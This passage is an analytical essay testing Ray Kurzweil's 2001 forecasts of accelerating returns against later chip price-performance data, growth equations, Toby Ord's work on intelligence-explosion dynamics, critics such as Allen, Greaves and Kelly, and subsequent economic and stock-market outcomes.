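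Three lines of increasing steepness can fit the same points as one smooth double exponential curve. The smooth curve implies that the doubling time will keep shrinking, but we can't predict from the three lines when the slope will next change or whether it will increase.

More than one smooth curve fits the data. A curve of the t² type, whose growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, can be made to agree with Kurzweil's formula in 1900, 1950 and 2000. Between those dates the two never differ by more than a factor of about 1.5, well within the uncertainty about the early machines. Extended forward, the t² curve reaches the computing capacity of one human brain for $1,000 in 2027 and that of the whole human race in 2060, the latter eleven years after Kurzweil's date. The century of data therefore supports a rising growth rate but doesn't show that the rate rises exponentially.

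Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), objected more broadly that Moore's law had never been valid. He showed how its meaning kept changing. In 1965 Gordon Moore counted the components on chips with the lowest cost per component and found that their number doubled every year. In 1975 he counted components on the most complex chips and expected their number to double every two years. By the 1990s people were using the law to mean that the computing power available at a fixed cost doubled every 18 months. Tuomi argued that the law had become popular, often against the evidence, because people were free to reinterpret it and select the data.

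Tuomi argued against exponential trends in 2003, and Kurzweil replied that growth was still exponential whatever the exact doubling time. His reply is a sound defence of exponential growth, since a linear trend would not produce a trillionfold improvement. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that the doubling time is shrinking.

### Hardware since 2001

The years since the essay are a better test than the data Kurzweil used to choose his curve, but the test has to allow for a change of units. From 2000 onward, his projections count the simple calculations that a neural network performs at each connection, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. The fair comparison is therefore with AI chips, which manufacturers design for this kind of arithmetic, rather than with desktop computers. The formula has no matching jump in 2000, so the change of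 units gives the hardware a hundredfold head start, which Kurzweil valued at about six years.

Even with this help, the hardware has fallen behind the formula. In *Chip performance per dollar*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, covers 24 kinds of AI chip sold from 2023 to 2025. It found that the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. The formula's doubling time of 0.9 years is well below the 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

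Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so one could choose a period that nearly matches the formula. A longer comparison avoids this problem. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which appeared in its sales data in 2025, is about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 of 2016, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years. Kurzweil's formula gives a nearly 800-fold improvement over the same nine years. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found even slower growth, with a doubling time of about 2.1 years for the graphics processors used in machine learning.

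The absolute level is harder to compare, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. With 8-bit arithmetic, $1,000 in 2001 dollars therefore bought roughly 3 × 10^14 calculations per second. The formula gives 5 × 10^16 for 2025, about 160 times as much, and reaches the actual 2025 level in 2018. Epoch AI's figures overstate what the hardware delivers for the money, since they use peak speeds and exclude the price of the server around the chip. At a doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in about 2036.

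Being a dozen or so years late is forgivable for a forecast of this size. An ordinary exponential forecast made in 2001 would have had the right general shape, while a linear one would have been badly wrong. But Kurzweil also predicted that the doubling time would keep getting shorter, which distinguishes him from other believers in Moore's law, and that prediction has failed so far.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil plots the best computing price-performance available from 1939 to 2023. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which also suggests a roughly constant growth rate. He writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when his 2005 book came out, which is a doubling roughly every 16 months. This is faster than Epoch AI's figure, partly because he tracks the best machines while Epoch AI averages over everything that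 buyers chose. However, the 2001 formula gives an increase of about 220,000-fold from 2005 to 2023.

### Whether spending raised the growth rate

The same figures can be used to test the mechanism. In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to N, the amount spent on computing. In his fitted formula, that growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or 1.2% a year. If the model is right, spending on computing also grew by only 1.2% a year.

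Spending on computation grew far faster than that. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers made 6,700 calculating devices in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. By 2005, according to Kurzweil's appendix, the world was spending about a trillion dollars a year on computation. If spending had grown by even 10% a year, the growth rate in the model would have risen nearly 14,000-fold in a century.

The boom in AI chips shows the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, so spending must be growing about 1.7-fold. Under Kurzweil's equation, the growth rate of price-performance should also be rising by about 70% a year, but its average since 2023 is about the same as its average over the nine years from the P100 to the GB300.

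One can fix the model by assuming that extra spending has a much weaker effect on knowledge. That would agree with what Bloom, Jones and colleagues found for transistors, but it would also mean that much larger budgets produce only a little acceleration.

### The falling price of AI results

The cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen much faster than Kurzweil's formula would suggest. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science, which cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04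 cents, a 750-fold fall and well above the average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had estimated a slower decline, of five- to tenfold a year.

These figures are not good evidence for the 2001 formula, which concerns the price of a calculation. The price of a benchmark score also falls when a better-trained model needs fewer calculations, or when competition forces companies to charge less. *The Price of Progress* attributes the decline to better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces such as competition. Hardware that improves by 49% a year accounts for only about a sixth of the halvings in a 13-fold annual fall in price.

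Better algorithms help Kurzweil's wider forecast, because a machine that needs fewer calculations can match people at a task before $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain. It is less clear that they support double exponential growth. A steady fall in prices of 47% a quarter is a plain exponential, and three years of data are too few to show whether the rate itself is rising.

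## From faster growth to the Singularity

Cheap computing alone wouldn't break the continuity of history. Kurzweil's argument also requires machines that think at least as well as people and speed up invention in general, including the invention of their own successors.

### What the essay means by the Singularity

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as technological change "so rapid and so profound" that it ruptures human history. He describes it as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, when technology seems to grow infinitely fast, though the growth rates remain finite. The rupture is relative to people whose minds still work at today's speed. He imagines a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster, so that a year for them is like a millennium. They use the time to make themselves faster still, and at a million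 times human speed they make a century of progress in an hour. (A million hours is 114 years, so this figure accounts only for their speed, not their greater intelligence.) Unenhanced people could not keep up, but Kurzweil expects people to do so by merging with the technology. The essay gives no date for the Singularity, which his 2005 book places in 2045.

The essay cites three earlier versions of the idea. It quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked in the 1950s that ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching a singularity in history, after which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *Why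 the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), credits the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge with first calling such an explosion a singularity. Vinge used the word in a 1986 novel, and in a 1993 paper he described an event, brought on by entities with greater than human intelligence, that would start a runaway process.

Good and Vinge both start from a machine that surpasses people. Kurzweil's version is closer to von Neumann's. His Singularity is the steep part of a curve that began with the first cells, and it comes from many technologies advancing together, not from computing alone. Evidence for one version therefore doesn't necessarily support another. If past milestones only appear to accelerate because of how historians remember them, as Schmidhuber suggested, Kurzweil loses much of his evidence, but Good's argument is unaffected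 because it doesn't rely on historical trends.

### Whether any point on the curve is special

Kevin Kelly objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in his online book The Technium, that no fixed part of an exponential curve is steep. On a linear scale, any exponential looks nearly vertical at its right-hand end. If the chart is extended by ten years, the stretch that looked vertical flattens out and a new one appears at the end. Someone drawing the same chart in 1800 could have concluded that the singularity was about to happen.

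Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the Singularity is not a discrete event. He replied that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which outsiders can't easily see past and where densities are large but not infinite. He said the level the curve has reached is what matters, again citing the Internet, whose early doublings few people noticed.

Kelly is right that no point on the curve is special, but Kurzweil is right that reaching a particular level can still matter. If a kettle warms by ten degrees a minute, the graph of its temperature is a straight line up to 100 degrees, where the water boils. We know the boiling point from studying water, not from the graph. Similarly, we can't learn from a chart of computing power which level will transform society. Kurzweil needs another basis for picking one, and he picks the level at which machines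 match human intelligence.

In the comments on Kelly's later version of the essay, someone who appears to be Kelly concedes much of this. He writes that a sudden change of phase could come any day, and that he had conflated such a change with an intelligence explosion.

### Three equations

Kurzweil insists that growth rates are finite, which matters because similar assumptions about feedback can give very different results. Let x be the level of technology, starting at 1, and log the natural logarithm.

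- If dx/dt = x, the growth rate is constant, and x = e^t. This is exponential growth.
- If dx/dt = x(1 + log x), the growth rate rises slowly as x grows. The solution is x = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential.
- If dx/dt = x², the growth rate is x itself. The solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1, a finite-time singularity.

| Time | dx/dt = x | dx/dt = x(1 + log x) | dx/dt = x² |
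|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 2 | 7.39 | 595 | – |
| 3 | 20.1 | about 194 million | – |

Moravec's models, from 1999 and 2003, led to a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil rejected that outcome in *Singularity Math Trialogue*, a correspondence with Moravec and Vinge published in 2003, on the same grounds as in his 2005 appendix. Because the world is finite, we can expect the x² equation to fail eventually, but the double exponential also outgrows a finite world, just a little later. The x² equation can still describe the years before it breaks down, even though it ends in infinity.

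The correspondence includes an admission that the data were not enough to distinguish double exponential growth from growth towards infinity. This is hard because the two columns in the table differ by less than half a per cent at t = 0.25 and by about 5% at t = 0.5, whereas estimates for early computers can be wrong by a factor of three.

### The time around the loop

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) has since given Kurzweil's side better support by showing that growth can outrun every exponential without ever reaching infinity. Economists usually write the feedback as dx/dt = kx^r, which reaches infinity at a finite date for any r above 1. This formula doesn't cover double exponential growth, so modellers who use it can easily miss the possibility. For any equation dx/dt = f(x), the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of the times needed for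 each small gain, which is the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting level to infinity. Starting from x = 1, this total is 1 for x² but infinite for x(1 + log x), which produces double exponential growth.

On these equations alone, double exponential growth still looks like an unlikely case between two more likely outcomes. More importantly, Ord argues that real feedback comes in steps. Engineers, or machines, have to finish one system before it can help build the next, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time stays constant, there are only finitely many steps before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so no rate of improvement can produce a finite-time singularity.

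Both cases below start at 1. In one, each loop takes a year and adds the square of the current level. In the other, each loop adds 1 and takes half as long as the one before.

| Loops completed | Constant loop time: year | Level | Halving loop time: year | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,806 | 1.875 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,263,442 | 1.9375 | 6 |

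The process on the right looks slow, but it completes infinitely many loops before the end of year 2 and so passes every finite level, while the one on the left never reaches infinity. Reaching infinity in a finite time requires the loop time to shrink fast enough. Moravec found that a linear speed-up from one generation to the next was too slow, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while a quadratic one was enough, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64.

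Ord thinks it very unlikely that loop times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, the main training of a new model takes months, and rewriting the software around a model takes seconds. The quick loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains. He sketches a plausible course in which growth accelerates while machines take over the research and shorten the loops, settles into a faster exponential once the loops can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

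This supports Kurzweil's view that growth rates stay finite, but gives less support to his double exponential. If each loop multiplies capability by the same factor and loops can't get shorter than some minimum time, the doubling time eventually stops shrinking. A rupture in Kurzweil's sense could still happen. Ord notes that if machines merely made AI research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, even though the shape of the curve would not change.

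Whether machine intelligence grows exponentially or faster also depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### From hardware to intelligence

These equations don't explain how a fast computer becomes intelligent. Kurzweil granted that the software was a separate problem, and his main solution was to copy the brain's design. One could freeze a brain and scan it slice by slice, or improve the scanners that work from outside the skull. He thought the most practical method would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries to record every relevant detail up close. He expected this technology by about 2030.

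The essay gives two reasons for confidence. The first is that the human genome project finished slightly ahead of schedule, although critics had said it would take thousands of years at the speed of the early equipment. The second is that the brain's design must fit in the genome. Kurzweil estimated that the design takes up about 100 million bytes once repetition is removed, roughly the size of Microsoft Word, although experience then makes a brain more than ten million times as complex. As a working example, he cited Lloyd Watts's software model of part of the human auditory system, which located and identified sounds in real time.

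The comparison with the genome project works well for brain scanning, where researchers repeat a known measurement and faster machines help directly, but less well for understanding what the scans show. The size of the genome is also a weak guide to how hard the brain is to understand, because a short set of instructions can be very hard to decipher when it relies on the chemistry of cells to carry it out.

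Kurzweil also saw a second route to human-level machine intelligence. He expected computers to be able to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and then to work through the world's books, journals and web pages. He argued that, whichever route succeeded, a machine at human level would "necessarily soar past it", because machines can copy what they learn. For example, his company spent years training one computer to recognise speech, and anyone could then download the result in seconds.

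### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software step. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but not on Kurzweil's timetable. Their main argument was that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further advance gets harder. They called this the complexity brake. They also argued that breakthroughs come irregularly, whereas Kurzweil's timetable requires brain science to speed up enormously.

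AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes the argument in terms of three possible sources for the software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would produce the software by 2045. They argued that even a perfect brain scan would not be enough, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how the bird flies.

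In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen and Greaves seemed not to have read his 2005 book, since they cited only the 2001 essay. He also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he says that researchers must learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and can then use those methods to guide the design of intelligent systems. This is a fair account of his main proposal. But Allen and Greaves had some basis for their reading, because the 2001 essay also describes "downloading" a particular person's brain, and says that this requires an understanding of local processes, not necessarily of all the higher-level ones.

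The sceptics have been more accurate about brain science so far. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 another group published one for a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody is scanning one with robots inside its capillaries, as Kurzweil proposed.

But Allen and Greaves also wrote that the necessary software could not exist without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and later progress in AI has weakened that claim. AI developers took Kurzweil's second route. They trained large neural networks to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, then trained them further on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The networks were loosely inspired by the brain, but nobody copied their design from a scan, and their makers understand only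 part of how they work. The complexity brake has much less effect on engineers who can improve a system by training it and testing the result than on people who are trying to explain a mind.

So Kurzweil was wrong about the main route but roughly right about the alternative, including its timing, since language models became good enough to attract wide attention around 2020. The change of route also makes his hardware dates a weaker guide to when intelligent machines arrive. Developers didn't have to wait until $1,000 could buy the computing power of a brain, because they trained these models in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

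### Machines that work on their successors

Good's argument depends on machines that can design better machines, and Kelly doubted that intelligence alone is enough for this. He argued that a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but can't create a mind smarter than its own, and that people might be in the same position. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees lack the hands and the brain capacity to create technology, while people had already begun to model parts of their own brains.

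People have since built machines that surpass humans at many kinds of intellectual work. How much those machines contribute to the next generation is now a practical question. Ord lists several ways AI has helped with AI research, though he calls them minor. AI systems have found better methods for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices. They have also helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

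This is the kind of feedback the essay describes, but the work people still have to do limits how much research speeds up. If machines did half of all research work instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so research as a whole would go only twice as fast. The gains become very large only when little work remains for people to do.

In Ord's terms, machines now do some of the work in the loop, and people do the rest. How growth continues depends on how short the loop can eventually become, which nobody knows. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out explosive growth, and he suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

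### Economic growth and other corollaries

The essay's economic forecast is easier to test. Kurzweil argued that the boom of the 1990s was not a bubble, that recessions would be shallow and short, and that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. He discussed a rate of 3.5% a year, which policymakers then treated as an upper limit. If that rate doubled every decade, it would reach 7% after ten years and 14% after twenty, and by 2026 the economy would be about ten times its 2001 size.

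The US economy has grown by about 2% a year after inflation since 2001, and is now about 1.7 times as large as it was then. It grew fastest in 2021, by about 6%, as it recovered from the pandemic. The recession that began in 2007 was the longest since the Second World War.

Kurzweil could object that official statistics miss improvements in quality. He cites an estimate that the quality of existing goods rises by 1.5% a year, while statisticians count only 0.5%. Adding the missing percentage point gives growth of about 3%, still far below 14%. The correction also wouldn't reveal an acceleration if the error is the same size every year.

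Share prices also fell short of Kurzweil's forecast. He had said that they should triple, adding $40 trillion, once investors gave up the linear outlook, and he expected his view to spread over "the next several years". Instead the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost more than a third of its value between March 2001 and October 2002. It did not reach three times its March 2001 level until about the start of 2021, a gain of less than 6% a year before dividends. Even if growth had sped up as he forecast, share prices might not have tripled, because new companies might have taken the profits and higher interest rates might have reduced what future profits were worth.

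In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus, whose price series for computing supports part of Kurzweil's case, examined why so much cheap computing has had so little effect on growth. In his model, the effect depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, cheap computing takes over more and more of production and growth accelerates. If not, whatever stays scarce holds the economy back, and each further fall in the price of computing matters less. Most of his tests, including the one for accelerating productivity growth, came out against an approaching singularity. Capital's share of income had been rising, as the theory requires, but only slowly. His data mostly predate the present generation of AI, which may replace human work much more easily than earlier computers did.

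Kurzweil ends the essay by arguing that any civilisation with computers would, within a few centuries, spread outward at close to the speed of light. Since we have found no sign of one, he concludes that we are probably alone. But the lack of signs would fit equally well with many civilisations whose growth levelled off early.
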